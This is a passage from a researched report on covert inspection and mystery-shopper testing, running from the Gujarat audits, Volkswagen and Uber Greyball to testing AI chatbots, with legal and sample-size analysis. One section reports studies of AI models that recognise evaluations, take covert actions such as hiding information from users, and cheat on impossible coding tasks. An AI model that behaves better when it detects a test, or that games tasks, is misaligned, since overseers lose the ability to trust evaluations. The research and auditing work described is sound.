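| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent and the average gap between the auditors' and engineers' pollution readings by 70 percent.

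Auditors made appointments and the engineers did not, so a factory could have run its filters properly on the day of the audit and the auditor's low reading could have been accurate. But that would not easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, and it would not explain why the same audit firms behaved differently under the two sets of rules. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both groups. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the auditors were responding to incentives.

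About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the factories became.

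The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay incentive mattered. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If auditors were assigned at random without back-checks, a factory could bribe its auditor.

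Back-checks can deter cheating even if they cover only a small share of visits. Suppose an auditor falsifies the readings at ten factories, each with a 20 percent chance of a back-check. The chance that the engineers visit none of them is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. One mismatch would not prove fraud, because pollution changes from day to day, but consistently low readings from the same auditor would be hard to explain that way.

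### Pressure on nursing home inspectors

American nursing homes can put pressure on the agencies that employ their state inspectors, even though they don't choose or pay the inspectors. In 2008, GAO sent questionnaires to inspectors and agency directors to find out why inspections missed serious faults or recorded them as minor. Replies came from 2,340 inspectors, 61 percent of those eligible, and from 50 directors.

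About 20 percent of the inspectors said their agency had at least one practice of not citing faults. Some said they were not supposed to cite certain faults or rate them above a certain severity. The most common practice, which 12 percent reported, was letting a home correct a fault instead of recording it. The reports were concentrated in a few states, and in five of them more than 40 percent of inspectors described such a practice. Only four agency directors acknowledged one, and only one of them was from those five states.

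More than half of the inspectors said that supervisors at least sometimes removed faults from their reports, but GAO could not tell who was right. An inspector may have had too little evidence and mistaken a reasonable correction for an instruction to be lenient, or a supervisor may have wanted to avoid a dispute. In either case, one director said, inspectors whose findings are overruled may stop citing similar faults.

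Twelve directors reported pressure from homes, the industry or legislators, and seven of them said it had at least sometimes led to missed or understated faults. Officials in one state said industry groups had threatened to block the confirmation of the agency's director if inspectors cited more serious faults. Officials in another said the governor's office had told the agency not to recommend penalties. These are the officials' own accounts, but directors had little reason to invent stories that made their inspections look unreliable.

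Tougher penalties can make this problem worse. In January 2000, CMS introduced immediate penalties for homes where inspectors found harm to residents on successive visits. Citations for harm to one or a few residents then fell from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000. Homes may have improved, but GAO suggested that some states had avoided issuing citations that would have triggered a penalty.

GAO recommended that CMS tell states to end these practices, that it watch for unusual patterns in citations, and that it encourage agencies to report outside pressure. CMS agreed, but GAO had no measurements of whether such steps work. There is better evidence for the changes in Gujarat, although public inspectors already have some of the same protections, such as a salary that the home doesn't pay.

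Outside inspectors can also help when a state agency comes under pressure. One agency stopped an inspection because of pressure from the home and asked CMS to finish it. Six weeks later, a federal team found many of the same problems the state inspectors had seen. One case doesn't show how often this would work, but the federal team depended much less on the goodwill of local politicians.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

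An honest inspector with no pressure to be lenient can still get a false result if the thing they are testing behaves differently during the test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory emissions test. The cars kept their emissions within the legal limit during the test, but on the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which can damage people's lungs.

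Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed the problem by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for repair, but California's regulator retested them and found that their emissions were still too high. In September 2015, the company admitted what it had done, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

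Regulators put every car through the same procedure so that they could compare the results fairly, but this also made the test easy for the cars' software to recognise. Medical researchers who send the same invented patient to many doctors run a similar risk, because a doctor who hears about the case can spot the next tester.

The remedy for cars was to measure emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory, and the European Union has since added road tests to its approval process. Such tests can reveal a lot, as the large gap that the West Virginia researchers found shows. A regulator can also keep a standard test for comparisons and check its results with less predictable ones.

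### Uber's Greyball tool

Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. One evening, a city official booked four rides within half an hour from outside a concert hall, and the driver cancelled each time. Uber was using a tool called Greyball, which marked the accounts of people it believed to be officials and stopped them from getting rides.

Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had used its Greyball tool to mark 17 accounts, and the city identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. Over two weeks, Uber denied 29 ride requests from the city's enforcement officers. Willamette Week (2017) reported that inspectors could tell in 2014 that Uber was evading them but didn't know how. The method became public only in March 2017, when the New York Times reported on it. Four current and former Uber employees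 had described the tool and supplied documents, according to the Times report as quoted by Gruber (2017). Days later, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials (Fortune, 2017).

Volkswagen's evasion was harder to notice than Uber's because the cars passed the official test. Inspectors could tell from Uber's cancelled rides that something was wrong. If Uber had sent its best drivers instead, inspectors might have concluded that the whole service was good.

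The Portland Bureau of Transportation looked for this kind of evasion in its later inspections. Its officers usually booked rides through the app, which would have let a company choose the driver, but at the airport they could inspect waiting cars without booking. If Uber or its competitor Lyft had sent better drivers to known inspectors, drivers should have done better in the inspections booked through the app. The city found no marked difference between the two groups of drivers in how often they failed or why, and their ages and lengths of service were also similar.

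This is reasonable evidence that neither company was choosing drivers for inspectors on a large scale after April 2015, when Portland began licensing such services. The comparison would be less likely to reveal occasional evasion, and drivers at the airport may differ from those elsewhere in the city. The bureau warned that finding no evidence did not prove that nobody had used such a tool.

Portland also asked 60 other American agencies about their experience. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a company had used software to obstruct their officials, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a problem may have been more likely to answer, so these figures can't show how common the practice was.

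In 2015, Portland had already banned companies from blocking officials, and after the investigation the bureau recommended clearer penalties. The bureau did not measure whether the ban changed companies' behaviour, though according to Uber's records, the company removed the marks from the officials' accounts on the day the licensing trial began.

### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a particular test, but an AI model may detect a test without being programmed to do so. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It matters for inspections if the model then behaves differently from how it would with a real user.

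*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing. The study shows that models can often recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not how often they think about it without being asked.

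Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied this second question with OpenAI in September 2025. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Afterwards, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 0.4 percent of tests, down from 13 percent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

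The researchers also found that models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being in a test. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from models recognising the test. The researchers could count only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. But a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would have anyway.

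The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) examined one way of doing this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation to test another and other models score the result. They gave the testing model a real software project as inspiration. The scenarios became clearly more realistic in two of the ten comparisons; in one, the realism score rose from 6.8 to 8.3 out of 10. Realism changed little in the other eight, which already scored at least 7.4.

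In the same two comparisons, the models under test also cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Their average cheating scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8, where 1 is the lowest possible score. If the models had been behaving well only because they recognised the tests, more realistic tests should have revealed more cheating. But the real project may also have led the testing model to invent situations that gave less opportunity to cheat. Nearly all the scores for evaluation awareness were at the bottom of the scale, so they don't show which explanation is right. Each comparison used only about 20 tests per condition. The results show most clearly that a small change in how researchers set up a test can greatly change how much bad behaviour they find.

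### What this means for a service with real customers

The 20.6 percent figure does not mean that an AI-run service would recognise a fifth of its mystery shoppers, because laboratory tests of deception often put a model in an unusual situation, such as one in which it has an obvious reason to lie. A tester who asks an airline's chatbot for a refund can send the same message as a real customer, and if the account looks the same too, the chatbot cannot tell them apart. The chatbot is more likely to recognise testers if they ask about cases that few customers would raise, or if many of them use the same script.

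The laboratory results show that good behaviour in a test does not prove good behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid refund requests, but makes no mistakes when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, testers will find an error rate of 8 percent, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 90 percent, they will find an error rate of 1 percent and may conclude that the service is fine. Sending more testers would reduce the margin of error around that 1 percent, but would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate of 10 percent.

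A chatbot that tries to detect testers might also misclassify some real customers as testers and treat them better. If it could not distinguish the two at all, it would have to treat everyone as a possible tester, just as a nursing home that can't predict its inspections has to treat every day as a possible inspection day.

The company that runs the service may also be able to identify testers even if the AI model can't. The company can see accounts, payments and locations, as Uber could, and it could send suspected testers to a better model or to a human. A study of whether the model recognises tests would not detect this. Inspectors could look for it by comparing how the service treats their accounts with how it treats ordinary customers who make the same request.

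### Why ordinary customers are harder to single out

Inspectors are easier to identify than customers because there are few of them and they have things in common. They may work in the same building, pay with the same employer's cards and use a service mainly to test it, whereas an ordinary customer has a history of real purchases. In Portland, at least 16 of the 17 accounts that Uber marked belonged to officials.

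Finding a few testers among many ordinary customers would be much harder. Suppose 100 of a company's million customers are secretly testers with real accounts. The company has a program that correctly identifies 90 percent of the testers and wrongly marks only 1 percent of the ordinary customers. The program would mark 90 testers and about 10,000 ordinary customers. If the company refused service to every marked customer, it would turn away more than 100 ordinary customers for each tester.

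These numbers are less of an obstacle if the company gives suspected testers better service instead of refusing them. Giving better service to the 10,000 real customers it mistakes for testers might cost it little, and the other 990,000 would still get the ordinary service. So regulators can't rely on numbers alone to protect a covert test.

Customers who volunteer as testers can also become easier to detect once they test regularly. If 100 volunteers ask the same unusual question in the same week, the company can find them by looking for that question. They are harder to find if each makes only a few requests, at different times and for things they might really want. Volunteers also may not know what the rules require, so someone else has to judge whether the service treated them correctly.

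## Testing AI-run services by using them as a customer

In an AI-run service, an AI system deals with the customer or makes a decision that an employee might otherwise make. A tester can use such a service like any other customer, and in recent years campaigners, journalists and government auditors have tested automated services this way. They found several prices for the same box of eggs, refusals to tenants who had housing vouchers, and insurance subsidies for people who did not exist. Their evidence is much stronger on what customers received than on why, because a customer sees a price or an answer but not the process that produced it.

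### The same groceries at different prices

Instacart is an American service for ordering supermarket groceries online. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose AI software runs pricing experiments. A customer who sees eggs at $4.79 cannot tell that somebody else sees them at $3.99, so a test needs many people to check the price at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, organised such a test with Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation.

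In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Four tests took place on video calls, and one in a conference room about a mile from the store. Researchers helped the volunteers add the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time, so a routine price change during the day could not explain the differences in price. The volunteers chose to collect the order or gave the store's address, so the distance to their homes could not affect the prices. They sent in screenshots without buying anything.

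Only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable records. Some did not want to open an Instacart account, and others chose the wrong size of cereal box or left items out of their screenshots. These losses would bias the result if they depended on the prices people saw, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The gaps between whole baskets were smaller, because a volunteer with a high price for one item often had a low price for another:

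| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative put the average gap at about 7 percent, slightly more than the average of these five, and calculated that it could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. A household that got high and low prices at random would pay close to the average. The study is therefore much better evidence that customers saw different prices than of how much this cost any one family.

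Many volunteers saw the same price as other volunteers on every item in the basket. At the Saint Paul store, nearly all of them fell into one of seven groups within which everyone saw the same prices. This would be very unlikely if the software had chosen each price separately for each customer. If 14 items each had two possible prices, there would be more than 16,000 combinations, and it would be unusual for even two of 40 shoppers to share one. Instacart's system probably put customers into groups and gave each group its own prices.

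The researchers compared prices by volunteers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart to see whether any of these traits might explain who was in which group. They found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. With an average of about 39 usable records per store, they could have missed a modest effect, especially among small groups of volunteers. They also did not ask volunteers in the Safeway tests about their shopping history.

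Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. It said the tests were short and limited to ten retailers. The results are consistent with that account. But Instacart also advertised tools that let retailers aim offers at new customers or at people near a competing store, and it acknowledged that food brands might use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts. In one Washington test, a bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked larger to some people. Volunteers can document such a difference, but investigators would need the company's records to find out why it occurred.

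The test also helped reveal who was setting the prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not control the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been experimenting with the size of that charge. An inspector who asked only for Target's pricing records would have missed this.

Groundwork Collaborative and its partners published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart stopped letting retailers test different prices for the same item, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts. Reuters had already reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Instacart, and in January 2026 New York's attorney general asked the company for details of its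 pricing agreements. Instacart had offered price tests since 2023 and declined to say how many customers the tests had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

### A leasing assistant and tenants with vouchers

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, near Chicago, with a Housing Choice Voucher, a government benefit that pays part of a poor tenant's rent. The property manager, Harbor Group, had an AI leasing assistant on its website. When she asked about her voucher, the assistant replied that the company would not accept it. She complained to Open Communities, a local fair housing organisation.

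Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes an investigation that lasted more than six months and covered several states. The organisation concluded that the assistant, supplied by the company PERQ, identified people with vouchers and automatically turned them away. Open Communities (2024) later said it had examined the assistant's replies at more than 100 properties. Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor Group, PERQ and several related companies in September 2023.

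They argued that the refusals discriminated by race, even though the assistant could make them without knowing anyone's race. African Americans make up 78 percent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 percent in the Chicago area, far more than their share of the population. A matched-pair test by race would probably have missed this kind of disparate impact. Testers have to compare people with and without vouchers to detect the rule, then use population figures to show whom it affects most.

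The two sides settled in January 2024. Evanston Now, a local news site, reported that Harbor Group agreed not to refuse voucher holders solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to report voucher applications and refusals in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply assistants that illegally turn away voucher holders, and Open Communities would help write better answers. The companies admitted no wrongdoing and said they had settled only to avoid further legal costs.

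So no court ruled on whether the assistant had done what Open Communities alleged, or whether that would have been illegal. Open Communities was a party to the case, and its announcements do not give the number of conversations its staff held or the share that ended in a refusal. The companies' promise to change the assistant's answers suggests that the answers needed changing, but published transcripts would be stronger evidence.

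The reason for the refusals also matters, because it determines what the landlord needs to fix. Open Communities called the assistant "preprogrammed" and alleged that the refusals were intentional. If so, somebody chose the rule and the assistant applied it consistently, so the landlord would need to change its policy. A chatbot that composes its own replies could give the same answer by mistake, even if the landlord accepts vouchers. The landlord would then need to change its software.

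Harbor Group's reports on applications and refusals leave out people who give up after a discouraging chat, because they never apply. Open Communities could check for such chats at little cost by returning to the website and asking the question again.

### Twenty applicants who did not exist

The United States subsidises private health insurance for millions of people, who can apply through a federal marketplace. The marketplace's software checks applicants' Social Security numbers, incomes and citizenship against government records, and is supposed to request documents if something doesn't match. The software isn't necessarily AI, but testers face much the same problem as with an AI-run service, because it does many of the checks that a clerk would once have done.

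For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 people and applied for subsidised insurance for them. In October 2024 they submitted applications for four of these people, using Social Security numbers the government had never issued and incomes low enough to qualify. They made counterfeit documents with ordinary equipment and otherwise did what a real applicant would do, such as phoning when the website told them to.

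The marketplace approved all four for the last two months of 2024 and paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them. It then approved 19 of the 20 for 2025. GAO had abandoned the other application when an insurance broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one person's cover because GAO had not sent proof of citizenship. The other 18 still had cover in September 2025, costing the government more than $10,000 a month.

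Two of the four applications from 2024 went through the marketplace's own website, where the invented applicants failed the online identity check because they had no credit history. GAO got them past it with fake identity documents. For one of the two, the marketplace never asked for proof of income or citizenship. GAO applied so late in the year that the deadlines for any documents the marketplace did request fell after the insurance had ended.

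Brokers submitted the other two applications, and their software correctly marked the Social Security numbers as unverified. Both brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications anyway. The marketplace later confirmed one applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent. Because GAO followed each application to the end, it tested the staff as well as the software. An audit of the software alone could have found that it detected the false numbers but missed that people could get round the warning by phone.

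GAO says its results can't be generalised to everybody who enrols. All of its applicants were fake by design, so the 18 successful applications suggest that the checks have a low detection rate for fake applicants of this kind, not that 90 percent of enrolments are fraudulent. The test didn't measure the false alarm rate, which would require sending eligible applicants. It would be useful to know that rate before making the checks stricter, since a demand for more documents could also stop honest people from getting insurance.

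GAO used enrolment data to look for signs that real people were exploiting the same weaknesses. It found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers that had each received over a year's worth of subsidised cover within 2023. One number appeared on more than 125 insurance policies. Some of these cases could be typing errors or identity theft rather than invented people. Still, they are some evidence that people other than government investigators could exploit the weaknesses found in the covert tests.

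The marketplace had already approved most of GAO's invented applicants in tests for 2014 to 2016. GAO called its 2025 results preliminary, and GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (July 2026) still described the investigation as ongoing.

### Questions to public chatbots

Anybody can test a public chatbot by typing a question, and journalists began to do so soon after governments and companies put chatbots on their websites. New York City launched one in 2023 to help business owners understand the law. Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it for *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) by asking questions whose answers he could check against the city's rules. One question was whether landlords have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, which they do, with few exceptions. The chatbot answered correctly at least once, but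 when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

Lecher could show that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but not how often it did so across all the questions that business owners ask. He sensibly looked for faults on subjects where mistakes would be serious, so his results would give a poor estimate of the overall error rate. The chatbot also gave one correct answer, and a city official who asked the question once and got that answer would have concluded that the chatbot was working.

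Child-safety groups have used *sock puppets*, online accounts with invented identities, to find out how chatbots respond to teenagers. For *Fake Friend*, a 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API, the connection software developers use, and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 responses to be harmful.

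That percentage depends heavily on the 60 prompts, much as the share of unsuitable advice from British banks depended on how many shoppers needed their money back soon. The researchers wrote prompts on dangerous subjects, so 53 percent is not the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. Teenagers also use the app rather than the API, and a company can add safeguards to one and not the other. The conversations in the app are better evidence of what a child might see, but the API made it practical to repeat each prompt.

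In the same year, two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. For their report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The count depends on what the researchers considered harmful and how they steered the conversations. Even so, a company that says its service is safe for children can hardly dismiss hundreds of examples as rare accidents.

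Later in 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It was also facing lawsuits from parents and questions from regulators, so the tests were at most one of the reasons.

All these groups used adults to imitate children, whereas the Federal Trade Commission sent real teenagers to buy video games. Failing to buy a game does not harm a teenager, but it would be wrong to ask a 13-year-old to test a chatbot by discussing suicide with it. However, adults may write what they imagine a child would write. Researchers could reduce this problem by basing their messages on real conversations that families had agreed to share.

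### What changes when the employee is software

A chatbot conversation leaves an exact written record, so testers don't need a hidden recorder. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, a warning to landlords from the American law firm Spencer Fane, points out that testers can start such conversations repeatedly, from anywhere, and compare the transcripts. This removes much of the disagreement about what was said, though people can still disagree about whether the answer was acceptable. Because screenshots are easy to fake, careful testers also keep the original files, with the date and the account they used.

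The larger advantage is that a tester can repeat her questions. Many chatbots start each new conversation without any memory of the last, so she can ask the same question as often as she likes, whereas a letting agent would remember her if she asked 20 times. She can also change one word at a time, so the two messages in a matched pair can differ only in the name at the bottom.

Testers need this repetition because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a leasing chatbot wrongly turns away voucher holders in 30 percent of conversations, whatever their race. If a Black tester and a white tester each ask once, there is a 42 percent chance that it will turn away exactly one of them. So a single pair of tests could wrongly suggest discrimination or miss it. Adding an extra white tester, Ross's remedy for housing tests, is expensive with people, but with a chatbot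 it means sending one more message.

Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Spencer Fane notes that two applicants may get different levels of guidance because they phrase a question differently or the system interprets it differently. A test that uses one carefully written sentence may therefore miss a fault that affects people who write badly or in another language. If testers use many phrasings, they should use the same set for both groups, or they will confuse the effects of wording and race.

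Some services also treat customers differently according to their history. A new account may see different prices or advice from an account that somebody has used for years. Researchers can give a sock puppet a history by making it watch videos or browse products for a few weeks, but they have to guess what a realistic history looks like. They can also ask real customers to follow a script with their own accounts, as some of the Instacart volunteers did. Real accounts are harder for a company to single out, but no two have the same history, so comparisons between them are less exact.

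When many sites use the same system, a test at one can reveal a lot about the others. By contrast, a banker in one branch may give bad advice while the banker in the next is excellent. Harbor Group says it manages 55,000 apartments, and a mistake in a shared leasing assistant could affect applicants for all of them. If the company uses the same settings everywhere, testers might need to visit only a few of its websites. They should check that it does, because a landlord might give the assistant different instructions in states with different laws. Refusals at 100 properties that share one assistant are also not 100 independent pieces of evidence about leasing assistants in general.

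A company can also change a shared system everywhere overnight. When a bank retrains its advisers, some learn faster than others, so a tester would see a gradual improvement. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot, or rewrite its instructions, between one test and the next without telling anybody. If testers send all the messages from white applicants on Monday and all those from Black applicants on Friday, a change to the system on Wednesday could look like racial discrimination. Testers can avoid this problem by alternating the messages within the same hour. In the Instacart study, groceries were added to the baskets simultaneously, which avoided the same problem.

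Updates also limit how long a result remains useful. After a critical report, a company may correct the answers to the testers' exact questions but not to similar ones. If the testers publish all their questions, they can no longer tell whether the company has improved the service or only corrected those answers. They could publish half and keep the rest for a later test. A big improvement on the published questions and none on the others would suggest that the company had corrected only the published examples without fixing the underlying fault.

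Testing software also avoids one of the main objections to covert testing, which is that it deceives staff and wastes their time. But many automated services pass difficult cases to people, as happened when GAO's brokers rang the call centre, and a tester who books a viewing can still waste a human agent's afternoon. Testers can usually avoid this by stopping before a person gets involved, unless they want to examine the transfer to a person.

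### Who is allowed to test under a false identity

European Union law gives public authorities fairly clear powers to test services covertly. Regulation 2017/2394, on cooperation between consumer protection authorities, requires member states to give those authorities the power to buy goods or services as a test, under a cover identity if necessary. The regulation applies to breaches of EU consumer law that affect people across borders. A consumer authority could therefore open an account under an invented name to check whether an online shop's chatbot misleads customers in another country about refunds.

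Regulation 2019/1020 gives similar powers to the authorities that check whether products are safe and legal. They can obtain samples under a cover identity, take them apart to see how they work, and inspect business premises without notice. Article 74 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these rules to the AI systems it covers. It also lets authorities carry out covert sampling and unannounced inspections remotely.

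These product rules suit physical goods such as toasters better than chatbots. An inspector who buys a toaster owns it and can be fairly sure that others from the same batch are alike, whereas a chatbot stays on the company's computers, where the company can change it the next day. Repeated tests can partly make up for this. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, authorities can also demand documents and training data, and in limited circumstances the source code. They could use covert tests to find a suspicious pattern and then use these powers to look for its cause.

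Journalists, charities and university researchers have none of these powers. In the United States, they used to worry mainly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that prosecutors might have used against people who broke a website's terms of service. Academics who wanted to use invented profiles to test job websites for discrimination challenged the law in court. In 2018 the court found that they had a free speech interest in harmlessly misrepresenting who they were, and in 2020 it dismissed the case because the law did not cover their plans. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

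Laws against fraud may now be a bigger problem, according to Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler's *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). The issue arose when their team wanted to test whether simple disguises and other people's identity cards could fool websites that check customers' ages. The team had made sure it would not gain unauthorised access to any computer, but the plan still involved giving false information.

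The broadest of these laws is the federal wire fraud statute. Prosecutors have to prove that somebody told an important lie, intended to defraud, used an interstate communication such as the internet, and would have deprived the victim of money or property if the plan had worked. The Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property, so a company might argue that a tester used deception to obtain its secrets, even if the tester paid the normal price and took nothing else.

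Testers could reasonably answer that argument by citing *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), in which a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over a television programme's undercover visits to eye clinics. The court reasoned that a scheme to expose bad practices publicly is not fraudulent. Other courts have been less sympathetic to undercover reporters, and it is unclear how they would treat somebody who deceived only a computer. Xiao and colleagues argue that this uncertainty can stop research even if nobody is prosecuted, because universities and funders may not want to become the test case. Some researchers also risk more than others. A foreign student convicted of fraud could lose her visa, so she has more to fear than a professor with a permanent post.

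Breaking a website's terms of service is usually less serious. The terms almost always forbid using the site for anything except its intended business, which rules out most tests. A company that sued would have trouble recovering much money from a tester who had done no damage, but it could end the study by closing the tester's account.

The legal risk depends largely on how much a test requires people to lie. The Instacart volunteers could use their own names and only had to fill a basket they did not intend to buy. A tester who asks a leasing assistant about vouchers may have to claim to need an apartment. GAO's investigators used invented people, false Social Security numbers and counterfeit documents to obtain subsidies, and a private researcher who copied them could face prosecution. But GAO's tests went furthest into the system. A researcher who stopped at the first request for documents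 would not have learned that the marketplace could approve an applicant who never sent them.

Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to lie only as much as the study needs, pay the usual price and avoid receiving anything of value. They also suggest asking the company for permission. This removes most of the legal risk, but it tells the company that testers are coming and may give it influence over the study. A company could limit that problem by agreeing to tests at any time over the next year without learning the dates, the questions or the names on the accounts. It would then know about as much as bank staff whose employer has told them to expect mystery shoppers.

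## How many tests AI services would need, and who can carry them out

Ten people at The Markup were enough to show that New York's chatbot gave illegal advice about housing vouchers. Showing that a chatbot almost never gives illegal advice takes far more tests. If one answer in 100 is wrong, a tester who asks ten questions has a 90 percent chance of getting ten correct answers.

### The number of clean tests

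Suppose a service fails in a share *p* of its interactions, and a tester always notices a failure. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean tests, the tester can rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence if:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The table gives the exact number of tests and the time they would take at 20 minutes each.

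| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10,000 |

A tester who works 1,600 hours a year would need more than seven months for the 2,995 tests. The tests would cost €75,000 to €150,000 at the €25 to €50 that retail chains paid for each mystery shopping visit.

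The formula does not include the number of customers, so a service that holds 10 million conversations a month needs no more tests than one that holds 100,000. This is true even though 2,995 tests cover 3 percent of the smaller service's monthly conversations and only 0.03 percent of the larger one's. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a month at the larger service, which is a good reason to set it a stricter target.

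The formula works only if the tests are a random sample of the questions customers ask. A tester who asks about vouchers 2,995 times learns how reliably the chatbot answers that question, but not how reliably it answers questions about parking permits.

A good service can also fail such a strict standard by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 tests. A regulator could allow one failure and increase the number of tests to about 4,740, which gives the same confidence and reduces the good service's chance of failing the standard to 8 percent. Bad services take far fewer tests to catch. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a tester has an even chance of finding a failure within 69 tests, or 23 hours.

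### Missed failures, customer groups and updates

Testers, like inspectors, miss some failures. If they notice a share *s* of them, the number of tests needed rises to about 3/(*p* × *s*). With a detection rate of 60 percent, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,992 clean tests instead of 2,995. As with repeated visits, extra tests do not help with a kind of failure that no tester would recognise. False alarms also add work, because an expert has to examine each one. If testers wrongly mark 1 percent of sound conversations as failures, 2,995 tests will produce about 30 false alarms.

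An overall result can hide bad service to a minority. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's customers write in broken English, and it gives wrong answers to 1 in 100 of them but to no one else. The overall rate of wrong answers is 1 in 2,000. A random set of 2,995 tests would include only about 150 from this group, and there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 2,995 would find a wrong answer. The regulator could then correctly announce that fewer than 1 in 1,000 customers get a wrong answer, even though the rate in this group is 1 in 100. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 separately for each of eight groups, testers would need 2,995 tests per group, or 23,960 in total, which would take about 8,000 hours.

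Software updates may add more work, because a clean result applies only to the version tested. If the company updates its chatbot every month and the count starts again each time, ruling out 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 12,000 hours a year, or between seven and eight full-time testers. With weekly updates, 25 people would have to work full time to finish each round before the next version arrived.

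### Ways to manage with fewer tests

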